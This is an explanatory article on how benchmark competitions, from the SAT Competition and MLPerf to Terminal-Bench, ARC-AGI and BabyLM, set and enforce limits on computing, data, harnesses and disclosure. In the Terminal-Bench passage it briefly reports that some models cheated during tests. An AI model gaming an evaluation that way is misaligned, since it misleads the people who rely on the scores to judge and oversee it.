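# How benchmark competitions define admissible resources and enforce them

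## What a competition compares, and which resources can distort it

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring answers. In a benchmark competition, many teams try the same problems and an organiser ranks their programs on a public leaderboard. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the competition platform Kaggle, defines an AI competition as a task with an objective scoring function that independent teams attempt in parallel during a limited period. This definition does not specify what teams may use, such as data, machines, other people's code or help from an AI model. An admissible resource is anything that can raise a score and that the rules allow, and the choice of these resources largely determines what the ranking means.

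Two teams can enter equally good methods and get different scores because one had more training data, more machines or more tries. The 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph, partly illustrates this. ImageNet's results page lists two entries from SuperVision, a team of three researchers at the University of Toronto. The entry that used only the organisers' training data missed the right label 16.4% of the time, and the entry that also used extra ImageNet data missed it 15.3% of the time. Judging by the file names, the better entry also combined seven networks rather than five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra data. SuperVision would have won with either entry, since the best rival's error rate was 26.2%. But a gain of 1.1 points would have lifted the fourth-placed team to second, because less than a point separated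 the two.

### Six terms in a score

The general idea fits in one line:

*score = f(method, data, computing, outside help, test-set feedback, chance)*

A ranking of methods means something only if the organiser fixes the other five terms, measures them or gets entrants to disclose them.

Data covers both the amount of training material and how well it fits the test. Another 2012 ImageNet team, LEAR-XRCE, entered two versions of one classifier. The version tuned on the 2010 competition's data had an error of 38.0%, compared with 34.5% for the version tuned on the 2012 data. External data is material that the organisers did not supply. Computing means the processors, memory and time used to build and run an entry. Outside help includes borrowed code, human advice and, increasingly, AI assistance.

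Test-set feedback can raise a team's score without improving its method. Organisers usually keep a hidden test set, problems that entrants should not see before the final scoring. But if a team may submit a hundred variants and see the score of each, it can keep whichever one happens to suit those problems.

Chance also affects scores, and no rule can remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by AI systems at software-repair tasks from the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. A reported rise from 31% to 33% could therefore be due to chance. They recommend running each task several times and using a statistical calculation beforehand to decide how many runs are needed.

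Which ingredient counts as the method depends on what the organiser wants to compare, not on the formula. The competitions that come up repeatedly in this subject have made quite different choices.

### What the recurring competitions compare

The SAT Competition compares algorithms. A SAT (satisfiability) problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. A program called a solver must find values that make the whole formula true, or show that none exist. Engineers use solvers to verify hardware and software, and the competition's organisers say that many verification problems that seemed out of reach a decade ago are now routine. The organisers run the entries themselves, on identical machines, and rank them by PAR-2, the average running time over all problems, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. In the main contest, a solver must also output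 a certificate with each answer, either a solution or a proof, that a separate program can check.

In automated planning competitions, the entrants are programs called planners. A planner receives a starting situation, a goal and a domain, which describes the possible actions, when each is possible and what it changes. For a delivery firm, the actions might be loading, driving and unloading. The planner has to find a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. A track, or division, is a part of a competition with its own resource rules and ranking. The 2023 International Planning Competition had five groups of tracks (classical, learning, probabilistic, numeric and hierarchical task network, or HTN), and each group had its own website and organisers.

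ImageNet's yearly contest, which began in 2010, compared ways of recognising objects in photographs. The website Kaggle hosts machine-learning contests on many subjects. Entrants typically see a public leaderboard based on part of the test data while the contest runs, and a private leaderboard based on the rest decides the result. Kaggle's past contests provide good examples of how test information leaks. Sculley and colleagues describe one about detecting signals from space, in which the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels and left the timestamps intact, so competitors could work out the labels from the timestamps. Language models add the problem of contamination, in which the system receives the solution to a test problem during training or the test itself. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tried showed detailed knowledge of standard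 Kaggle test datasets.

Unlike most benchmark competitions, MLPerf compares machines and controls the learning method. It is a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, and its training benchmark measures how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set quality. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), the closed division controls the method by requiring a mathematically identical model, the same optimizer and training schedule, and the same order of data, and by restricting changes to the tuning settings. The open division keeps the dataset and the quality measure but lets submitters change most other things. To reduce the effect of chance, submitters repeat each measurement a set number of times, drop the best and worst results, and average the others. The result still varies by very roughly 2.5% either way for imaging benchmarks and 5% for others, according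 to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page.

The newest group consists of leaderboards for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks step by step using tools. The most frequent example here is Terminal-Bench. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, each Terminal-Bench task is a folder with an instruction, a self-contained computer environment and a test script. The agent must type commands until the environment passes the test. To do this, a model needs a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and time. Terminal-Bench found that some developers broke the rules when submitting results and that some models cheated during the test. It then began to require a transcript, a log of everything the agent wrote and did, for every successful attempt on its version 2.0 leaderboard.

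Terminal-Bench ranks pairs of model and harness, so it doesn't have to decide whether the harness is part of the method or a form of outside help. This is prudent because the harness can change which model scores higher. On the version 2.1 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beats the older Gemini 3 Pro by 70.7% to 66.3% when both run in Google's own harness. In Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's harness, the older model wins by 74.4% to 70.3%. Each score has an error margin of nearly three points either way, so luck may account for some of the reversal.

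The general size of the harness effect is uncertain. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, took the 20 models with at least three harness results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst score. The harness may not explain the whole gap, because these were public submissions that may also have differed in prompts, software versions and budgets. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), ran a more controlled comparison of two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from a related benchmark. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but the tokens (units of text) used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the choice of harness may affect cost comparisons even more than score comparisons.

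### Cap, separate track or disclosure

When organisers find a resource that could distort the ranking, they can forbid or cap it, give it a separate track, or allow it and require entrants to disclose it. Most large competitions combine these approaches.

A cap can keep entrants from scoring higher just because they have more of a resource, but it can also exclude the best methods. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares an agent with a longer time limit to a student with more time in an exam, since both may do better without knowing more. The SAT Competition allows pure portfolio solvers, which combine existing solvers written by different groups, only in its cloud track. But different solvers suit different formulas, so a portfolio may well be what a practitioner should use.

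A cap on computing can exclude the strongest systems. In 2025, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, held a Kaggle contest with tight computing limits that drew 1,455 teams. The winner solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task, while the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified by then solved 37.6% at $2.20. The two figures come from different hidden sets, so the gap is approximate, but the winning score was well below the state of the art. Caps are also hard to keep to when the most interesting entry exceeds them. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run on its semi-private test set to $10,000, yet the runs it published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

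Giving a resource its own track lets a competition admit excluded methods without distorting the main comparison. The 2026 SAT Competition has an experimental track for solvers whose techniques cannot yet produce certificates. It also has separate sub-tracks for solvers that an AI system wrote or tuned, which follow the same limits as other solvers but cannot win the regular prizes. These additions divide the entrants among more rankings. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page announces four tracks for 2026, each with two AI sub-tracks, which makes twelve possible rankings. The 2014 competition had thirteen tracks, although it split entries by type of problem as well as by resource. First place means less when a ranking has few entrants, and the organisers seem aware of this, since a solver in the experimental track gets an award only if it compares well with the top three in the main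 track.

Requiring disclosure excludes nobody and keeps all entries in one table. In MLPerf's open division, for instance, each entry must document how it departs from the closed rules. But documentation does not make results comparable, and *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) warns that open entries are generally not comparable with closed entries or with each other.

Disclosure also depends on people being thorough and honest. In 2012, SuperVision reported that its network had trained on two graphics processors for about a week, and a team from Jena gave its training time and memory. The other five teams' descriptions contain no such figures. More than a decade later, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* found token counts for only 45% of the attempts in Terminal-Bench's public logs, and dollar costs for 15%. The survey recommends that reports state at least the model version, the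 harness, the tools the agent could use, the policy on retries and time limits, the execution environment and, where available, token use and transcripts. Even a complete report may be false. Most scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* are self-reported, and the organisers tell readers they cannot verify them.

### Which algorithm is better, or what is achievable today

Which of these treatments is right depends on the question being asked. To find out which of two algorithms is better, a competition needs to hold everything else equal, even if that makes the conditions artificial. If the question is instead what the best achievable result is today, the competition needs to allow every legitimate resource and record what each entrant used.

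The SAT Competition bans portfolios because of what it sets out to compare. Its *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* state that the competition aims to advance core solving methods, and a portfolio of other people's solvers could win without advancing them.

MLPerf uses a closed division to compare machines and an open division, where entrants can choose their own methods, to show what a machine can do. The results can differ widely. *MLPerf HPC* (2021) reports that on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, the open entry for a cosmology model trained 3.38 times faster than the best closed entry. On another system, ABCI, the open division's advantage was 2.61 times for that model and only 1.12 times for a climate model. The closed result therefore badly understates what Fugaku could do, but the open results are a poor guide to which machine is faster because the gain from free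 choice of method varied so much.

A 2026 dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard it can be to define "everything else equal". The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, and its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under these conditions. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that scores tripled in the company's own harness, which kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next and summarised older material when the record grew long. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

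A uniform interface treats companies alike, but it puts some models at a disadvantage if they rely on memory that the interface discards. ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should be able to manage under such conditions, and anyone who shares that standard will consider the handicap part of the test.

The harness a model runs in can greatly change its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own memory features. In the second harness, the model still reached 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", and runs cost less at every setting. ARC Prize decided to publish and label both kinds of result from then on because they measure different things. That seems the best available solution when an organiser can afford to run everything twice.

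Labels don't help readers who overlook them. Press coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same mistake.

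## Limiting computing time, memory and hardware

Computing is the easiest term in the formula to express as a number. An organiser still has to decide what to count, where to set the limit, which machine to use and how to measure what each entry consumed, and any of these decisions can affect who wins.

### What to count

A program that keeps eight processor cores busy for ten minutes uses ten minutes of elapsed time (wall-clock time) but eighty minutes of processor time (CPU time). A limit on processor time therefore favours programs that do little computation in total, while a limit on elapsed time favours programs that finish quickly, even if they need many cores to do it.

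The 2011 planning competition limited processor time in its sequential tracks and elapsed time in its multi-core track. Linares López, Jiménez Celorrio and García Olaya explain in *The deterministic part of the seventh International Planning Competition* that planners in the sequential tracks had 30 minutes of processor time per problem, added up over every process they started. Planners in the multi-core track had 30 minutes of elapsed time on four dual-core processors, so they could use up to four hours of processor time. A parallel planner could enter a sequential track, but its processes had to share the 30 minutes. The SAT Competition (2013) made a similar distinction, giving sequential solvers 5,000 seconds of processor time on one core and parallel solvers 5,000 seconds of elapsed time on eight.

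Both kinds of time depend on the speed of the machine. Counting arithmetic operations avoids this, but only if the counter records all of them. In a contest on the platform AIcrowd, programs make predictions about small neural networks with a fixed budget of operations, which a tool called flopscope counts. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* set the budget at 272 billion. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers used to convert time spent outside flopscope into operations and count these against the budget. They now allow 0.4 seconds of uncounted time per network for bookkeeping, and a team that does real computation in that time risks disqualification.

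Memory needs its own limit, since programs can often save time by storing more. Competitions can also limit energy, and MLCommons publishes power measurements alongside some MLPerf results. Some competitions limit spending instead, which lets teams choose their own mix of resources.

### How the time limit can change the winner

The main track of the SAT Competition had a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem in every year from 2023 to 2026. Total computing time is one reason not to set the limit much higher. The track uses 300 to 600 problems, and a solver that reached the limit on 400 of them, one after another, would run for 23 days.

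The ranking uses PAR-2, the penalised average in which each unsolved problem counts as twice the time limit. The lowest score wins.

In an invented example with 400 problems, the ranking of two solvers depends on the time limit. Solver A is slow but eventually solves more problems than solver B, which is fast but stops solving new ones sooner.

| Time limit | Solver | Solved | Average time on solved problems | PAR-2 |
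|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 s | A | 300 | 500 s | (300 × 500 + 100 × 10,000) / 400 = **2,875** |
| 5,000 s | B | 290 | 200 s | (290 × 200 + 110 × 10,000) / 400 = 2,895 |
| 1,000 s | A | 240 | 200 s | (240 × 200 + 160 × 2,000) / 400 = 920 |
| 1,000 s | B | 280 | 120 s | (280 × 120 + 120 × 2,000) / 400 = **684** |

With the same two programs, A wins narrowly when the limit is 5,000 seconds and B wins easily when it is 1,000. Under the longer limit, each unsolved problem adds 10,000 seconds to a program's total. A solves ten more problems than B, which saves it 100,000 seconds and just outweighs the 92,000 seconds B saves by being faster on the problems it solves. Under the shorter limit, A loses 60 of its solutions and B loses only 10.

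The ranking also depends on the penalty for unsolved problems. If each counted as the time limit, B would win at 5,000 seconds as well, by 1,520 to 1,625. The two solvers would tie at a penalty of 1.84 times the limit, so the usual factor of two only just puts A ahead. No factor is obviously correct, because the choice depends on how much the organisers value an extra solution compared with a faster one. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), for solvers of a related kind of logical problem, switched its main ranking to PAR-2 that year. It kept its previous method, which counted definitive answers and used time only to break ties, as a secondary ranking.

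Organisers who record the time of every solution can work out the ranking at any shorter limit without rerunning anything. This would show readers whether the winner depends on the limit. It works less well if entrants designed their programs around the official limit, for instance by dividing the available time among several strategies.

The organisers of the 2008 International Planning Competition warned on its *Competing planners* page that some entries were "intimately tied to the particular competition format" and might do worse with a different time or memory limit. They advised researchers not to use the competition versions in experiments and to ask the planners' authors for a suitable version instead. A competition result may therefore be a poor guide to how a planner would perform under different limits.

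Planning competitions usually allow 30 minutes per problem, but the effect of this limit depends on the scoring. In 2011, most tracks scored a planner by dividing the cost of the best plan any entrant found by the cost of the planner's own plan. A planner whose plan cost 100 scored 0.8 if the best plan cost 80. Finishing early earned no extra points, so a planner that found a plan in one minute could spend the other 29 improving it.

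According to the Sparkle Planning Challenge (2018) announcement, each planner in the 2019 challenge, run on the Sparkle platform, had five minutes, 8 GB of memory and one core. The challenge ignored plan cost and scored only the processor time needed to find a plan, using PAR10, which counts an unsolved problem as ten times the time limit. A planner that quickly finds mediocre plans would suit this challenge much better than the 2011 competition.

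### The memory limit and the machine

The memory limit in the SAT Competition's main track has changed, while the time limit has been stable. The organisers allowed 128 GB in 2023 and 2024, when they ran the track on the StarExec computer cluster. In 2025 they moved it to BenchCloud, a system hosted in Munich, and lowered the limit to 30 GB. In that year's call for solvers, they attributed the change in resource limits to the new infrastructure. In 2026 they moved the track to a cluster in Karlsruhe and allowed 32 GB.

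All solvers in a given year have the same memory limit, so the ranking is fair in that respect. But a solver that uses a lot of memory could have done well in 2024 and run out in 2025. Results are also hard to compare between years, because a change in the number of solved problems may reflect new solvers, new problems, a different processor or less memory.

The competition separates sequential, parallel and distributed solving into tracks with very different machines:

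| Year | Main track | Parallel track | Cloud track |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition 2024 | 5,000 s, 128 GB | 5,000 s elapsed, 64 virtual cores, 256 GB | 1,000 s elapsed, 100 machines with 16 virtual cores each |
| SAT Competition 2025 | 5,000 s, 30 GB | 1,000 s elapsed, same machine | none |
| SAT Competition 2026 | 5,000 s, 32 GB | 1,000 s elapsed, same machine | 800 cores |

A virtual core is a share of a physical core, usually half, so 64 virtual cores usually correspond to 32 physical cores. In 2024, a cloud solver could use 1.6 million virtual-core seconds on one problem, about 320 times the main track's allowance, assuming a sequential solver uses one core.

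The best method may differ between the cloud track's 1,600 virtual cores and the parallel track's 64 threads. MallobSat, a parallel solver from the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes, had consistently come first in the cloud track since 2020 but did not win the parallel track until 2025, according to the group's *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025).

Expensive tracks can also attract few entrants. SAtRes (2026) reports that its system was the only qualified participant in the 2026 cloud track, and calls it the most powerful SAT solver because it solved more problems than any other system in the competition. That description is fair for the solver running on 800 cores, but with no rival on the same hardware, the result can't show how much of the performance came from the method.

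### Measuring what a program used

The standard Linux commands for measuring and limiting resources can fail when a program starts other programs, as many solvers do. *Reliable Benchmarking* (Wendler, Beyer and Löwe, 2026) describes three such failures. The command `time` may miss the processor time of these subprocesses. A memory limit set with `ulimit` applies to each process separately, so a program with a 1 GB limit can use 4 GB by starting four processes. If the organiser stops the main program, its subprocesses may keep running and slow down the next entry.

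The organisers of the SAT Competition and of software verification contests use BenchExec, a free tool that relies on two features of the Linux kernel. Control groups let the kernel treat all the processes of one run as a single unit, so it can measure and limit their total resource use. Namespaces give each run its own view of the file system and of the other processes, so runs can't interfere with each other.

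Interference between runs is often accidental. Wendler and colleagues found that one entrant in a verification competition cleaned up after each run by stopping every process on the machine that had the same name as certain popular solvers. This was harmless when the program ran alone, but it could have ended other runs on the same machine. Another program took ten seconds longer to start on some machines because of files it had left behind earlier, and its developers did not know this.

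Even a correct measurement can be unfair if the cores differ. Two runs on virtual cores of the same physical core compete for its execution units, and runs on neighbouring cores may share a cache. Memory close to a core is faster than memory attached to another processor. Some recent processors contain up to three kinds of core. Organisers can avoid most of these effects by running one problem at a time, but this leaves most of a large machine idle. In 2026, the SAT Competition planned to run eight problems at once on each 76-core machine. BenchExec reduces interference between simultaneous runs by assigning particular cores and nearby memory to each one.

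This approach suits programs that run on one machine. Wendler and colleagues don't cover networking and distributed tools, which matter little for most solvers but a great deal for AI agents, whose models often run on a company's servers where the organiser can't measure or limit resource use.

### MLPerf's availability categories

MLPerf does not cap hardware because its purpose is to compare machines. Submitters must use a prescribed learning method in the closed division but can choose their own in the open division, and they must describe their machine in both.

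MLCommons also tries to reduce the effect of luck on MLPerf training results. A run may happen to reach the required quality in unusually few epochs (passes through the training data). If it takes fewer than the reference version did with the same settings, MLCommons normalises the result to the expected number of epochs, except in its supercomputer benchmark.

A fast result is of little use to a buyer if nobody can buy the machine. MLPerf's submission rules therefore sort entries in every division into three categories:

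- **Available** systems must have a price, public evidence that they are on offer, at least one outside customer who has already rented or received one, and reasonable availability for others by the submission date. The software must be available too.
- **Preview** systems don't meet these conditions yet, but the submitter promises that they soon will. The deadline is the next submission round or 140 days, whichever is later.
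- **Research, development or internal** systems include experimental hardware and machines that a company built for its own use.

MLPerf marks a result in the preview category as invalid if the submitter doesn't return in time with an available system that performs at least as well, allowing for noise. This discourages companies from announcing speeds that their products never reach. A company that tries to avoid this requirement by entering a nearly finished product in the research category can't enter the same components as available until the round after next, or for 221 days if that is longer.

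The new system may differ in size from the preview system, which makes "at least as well" harder to define. For a smaller training system, the rules compare training time multiplied by the number of chips. A preview system with 512 chips that trains a model in 10 minutes uses 5,120 chip-minutes, so a system with 256 chips would have to finish within about 20 minutes. A larger system has to train the model in less time than the preview system did.

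The categories depend on submitters describing their systems truthfully, and competitors check one another's submissions before publication.

### Equal cost instead of equal hardware

Running every program on the same machine can be unfair when programs need different hardware. This is a problem in neural network verification, where a program tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. Some methods run best on ordinary processors (CPUs) and others on graphics processors (GPUs). *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that results from the field's first competition, in 2020, were not comparable because teams used their own hardware.

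The organisers then began to run the entries themselves, on rented cloud machines that cost about the same. In *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), all but one much weaker machine cost around $3 per hour. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list three choices for the latest edition:

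| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU | Tools that used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |

The top eight tools all ran on the g5 machine, and the three that chose the machine without a GPU came ninth, eleventh and twelfth. This suggests that a dollar buys more useful computing on some machines than on others, though it doesn't prove that the choice was unfair, since the strongest methods may suit GPUs. Equal rental prices also leave out other costs, such as commercial software. Several tools, including the winner, need Gurobi or MATLAB for at least some problems.

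Time limits are less uniform in this competition. Whoever proposes a set of problems sets the time limit for each problem, up to a total of six hours for the set. In 2021, entrants could propose sets themselves, so a team could choose limits that suited its own tool. The organisers have, however, reduced the value of speed by awarding a correct answer the same points whenever it arrives within the limit.

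Cloud rental is expensive for the organisers as well. Ladner and colleagues published their evaluation platform so that teams could test on their own servers first, and they hope the platform will make leaving the commercial cloud easier. If they leave, they will need another way to decide which machines count as equal.

In ARC Prize's 2025 Kaggle contest, each submission could use a machine with four GPUs for a limited time. ARC Prize (2025) valued this at about $50, and it was twice the computing allowed the year before. The main prize required 85% accuracy at roughly $2.50 per task. Submissions had no internet access, so teams couldn't use models that companies offer only as an online service. A separate leaderboard lifted the limits on computing and internet access but offered no prize.

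The caps also limit costs for whoever pays for the machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that teams made 15,154 submissions. If each had used its full allowance, the computing would have been worth about $760,000.

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, gave teams budgets in dollars and let them decide how to spend them. The teams' autonomous systems looked for security flaws in software and repaired them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that each of the seven finalists had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models during a final of about 143 hours. Cloud spending ranged from about $7,100 to $73,900 per team.

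With a budget of this kind, the competition partly measures how well a system manages money. The winning team's system assigned processors to each piece of software according to the remaining budget. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it expected mid-tier models to be good enough if it broke the work into small steps. Both decisions are sensible, and a security team with a budget would face similar ones. But the final scores don't show which system would have found the most flaws with unlimited money, or with the same amount of computing.

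The caps applied only to the competition rounds. During development, teams received $100,000 for cloud computing and $150,000 in credits from three AI companies. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's description of its system, teams could exceed the credits if they paid the difference. A wealthy team could therefore test more ideas before the final, where every system had the same budget.

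### Time limits for AI agents

Each Terminal-Bench task has its own limits on elapsed time, memory and processors. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* notes that official entries to version 2.0 may not override them. Task contributors set the limits based on their own use of resources, and some of the limits were too tight.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Eight of these had problems with the environment or its limits, and in some cases even the reference solution ran into them. The team raised limits that were too tight, giving the reference solution and the tests at least 1.5 times what they needed. The repaired benchmark became version 2.1.

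Raising the limits this far made a modest difference by itself. On three tasks the team changed only the limits, and the average success rates rose from 75.0% to 86.7%, from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0%. The largest improvements came on tasks where the team had also corrected the tests or instructions. All the repairs together shifted the scores of the 19 agents compared by up to 12 points, but the agents' ranking remained similar.

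Much longer limits had a greater effect. In an earlier abstract, Buchanan, Linderman and Re reported that switching from OpenAI's own harness, Codex, to Terminus-2 reduced the accuracy of the same OpenAI model by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. The full paper gives a slightly weaker result. Allowing up to 32 times the usual time closed a gap of about 20 points for GPT 5.4, but only reduced a gap of about 30 points to 5 for the smaller GPT 5.4 mini.

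Codex's apparent advantage was therefore mostly speed. With Terminus-2, the models could solve nearly as many tasks, but they often ran out of time first. This may also explain part of the harness effect in other Terminal-Bench comparisons, although the experiment covered only OpenAI models in two harnesses. Whether speed should count depends on the purpose of the test. It matters to a programmer waiting for a repair, but a timeout does not show that a model is incapable of a dangerous task.

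Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time under the standard limits. The share was 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, so the causes of failure can differ considerably between harnesses.

The smaller open models solved many more tasks as the time budget grew, but they levelled off below the stronger models. Buchanan and colleagues recommend setting a minimum budget that makes every task feasible, then testing how much the results change with more time. The second step is expensive, so they could test the longest limits on only some of their agents.

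## Limiting training data and prior knowledge of the problems

An organiser who runs the entries can enforce a time limit by stopping a program after 5,000 seconds. Limits on training data can't be enforced this way, because entrants usually train their systems on their own machines before the final scoring. The organiser receives a finished model and can rarely work out all the data it was trained on.

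Pretrained models make it harder to limit training data because they have already learned from a large body of material, often text or images from the internet, before an entrant adapts them to the task. In *Clarification on "No External Data" Rule and Computing Resources*, a forum thread on the contest platform DrivenData, an entrant writing as aiwei asked how a ban on external data applied to such models. The organisers replied that the ban stood, but that teams could use pretrained vision and language models if these were freely and openly available. Teams could therefore start from a model trained on millions of outside photographs, even though they couldn't add any of their own.

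### Provided data and outside data

The ImageNet competition listed SuperVision's entries with and without extra training data in the same results. But teams submitted predictions rather than programs, so the organisers largely had to trust the teams' descriptions of the data they had used.

A contest can enforce a provided-data rule much better if the organisers do the training themselves. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) describes a contest in which programs learned to play the video game Minecraft, partly from recordings of human players. Teams submitted training code for the organisers to run, and the code could neither contain nor download other datasets. The organisers deleted every file larger than 30 MB so that teams couldn't include a network they had already trained. A small network could still get through, since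 seven million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) fit into 30 MB at four bytes each. Teams could use pretrained models that were public by 5 June and hadn't been trained on Minecraft data.

The MineRL organisers also tried to limit what entrants knew about the game. They disguised its inputs and commands and banned attempts to undo the disguise. A team could reward its program for reaching unfamiliar situations, but not for approaching things that looked like trees, because the second reward would have given the program a human's knowledge that wood is useful.

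Retraining every entry is expensive, and few organisers could afford to do it for large language models. A narrower ban on training data costs less to enforce. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) forbids extra labelled data only for the kinds of perturbation (deliberate alteration) that appear in its final test. Teams may use unlabelled data, as well as labelled data for other perturbations. Ranked teams must submit a technical report within a week so that the organisers can check compliance.

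### BabyLM's word budgets

The BabyLM Challenge tests how well a language model can learn from roughly the amount of language a child encounters, so it mainly limits training data. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) set the limit at 100 million words for the Strict track and 10 million for Strict-Small. Teams may use the organisers' texts or choose their own, so selecting data is part of the method.

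Under a word budget alone, a model can read the same words any number of times. The 2024 challenge didn't limit repeats, and its results suggested that more passes through the data improved performance, which favoured teams with more computers. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers then capped the total number of words a model could read, counting repeats, at 100 million in Strict-Small and a billion in the other tracks, or about ten passes through a full budget. The 2026 rules keep these caps, which count words rather than passes, so a team with only 50 million words of text could go through it twenty times in the Strict track.

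The organisers had a scientific reason as well, since children don't hear everything they are told repeated hundreds of times. They considered capping computation, but decided that counting operations would be technically harder for teams than counting words and might put some off. Rich teams can still afford more trial runs, which Choshen and colleagues accept because poorer teams can at least repeat the resulting training recipe.

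Teacher models are the most obvious way around the budget. A team may train its own model with help from an external model, which may have read vastly more than 100 million words. The 2025 challenge had a separate track for this, with three named Llama models and any language model below a billion parameters as permitted teachers. In 2026, the organisers merged it into the Strict tracks and set these limits for the larger one:

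- The text that the teacher writes counts towards the student's 100 million words.
- The student may write at most 100 million words for the teacher to read.
- If the teacher gives numerical rewards instead of text, it may give at most 100 million.
- The student may not see the teacher's tokenizer (the tool that splits text into units), weights, internal states or output probabilities.

The last rule restricts distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. These probabilities contain much more information than the single word the teacher chooses. A team that wants to distil must count all the words the teacher trained on toward its own data limit, which rules out nearly every large model as a teacher.

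Some outside knowledge can still get in through the teacher, because teams may fine-tune it on any data and only the words it generates count toward the budget. This doesn't seem to have decided the results so far. According to Choshen and colleagues, no entry in the 2025 teacher track outperformed the models in the Strict track.

The 2026 multilingual track adjusts word counts for English, Dutch and Chinese by how many bytes each language needs to express the same content, so 100 MB of English is equivalent to about 105 MB of Dutch.

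Teams must link to any custom dataset and describe its composition. They must also submit copies of the model from different stages of training, 28 of them if the model uses the full billion words. The organisers want these copies so they can compare the model's progress with a child's. The copies may also make cheating more laborious, since a team that trained on undeclared text would need a believable series of earlier versions, but they don't prove that a team declared all its data.

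### From permitted data to permitted models

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, no longer limits training data in the constrained track of its main contest. In 2024, entrants in this long-standing track could still use only specified training data and pretrained models. WMT (2025) instead requires the final model to have fewer than 20 billion parameters and publicly released weights. Constrained systems compete only against each other, while unconstrained systems, including closed commercial ones, compete against everyone.

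Anyone can check a limit on size once the weights are public, which is a clear advantage over a limit on data. But the rules must still define what counts towards the limit. In *question regarding the restricted models' sizes*, Korenčić (2025) asked whether the limit applied to each model or to the total when a system used several. Tom Kocmi, one of the organisers, replied that this was hard to answer and asked for details. The rules of WMT (2026) apply the limit to the total parameters of all the models in an ensemble. They also count every parameter of a mixture-of-experts model, even though it uses only some of them for each word.

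The same rules let teams use larger models in intermediate steps such as distillation. A 19-billion-parameter entry can therefore learn from a model many times its size, which BabyLM's rules are meant to prevent. Allowing this suits WMT's goal of comparable systems that other research groups can build on, since a small model with open weights serves that goal wherever its knowledge came from. But "constrained" does not mean that the entrants had equal data, and readers who assume it does will misread the ranking.

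The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, which runs contests on Kaggle for programs that solve mathematical problems, has limited entrants to models released before a set date. Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* reports that entrants in the first contest could use only open-weight models released before 23 February. According to AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize*, that contest ran from 1 April to 27 June 2024. All entrants therefore had more than five weeks to study the same models before the start, and nobody could gain from a model released during the contest. The drawback was that the models were at least four months old by the end.

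Teams could still add their own training material despite the date, and the winners fine-tuned an existing model. But prizewinners had to publish their data, code, methods and model parameters so others could examine the material afterwards.

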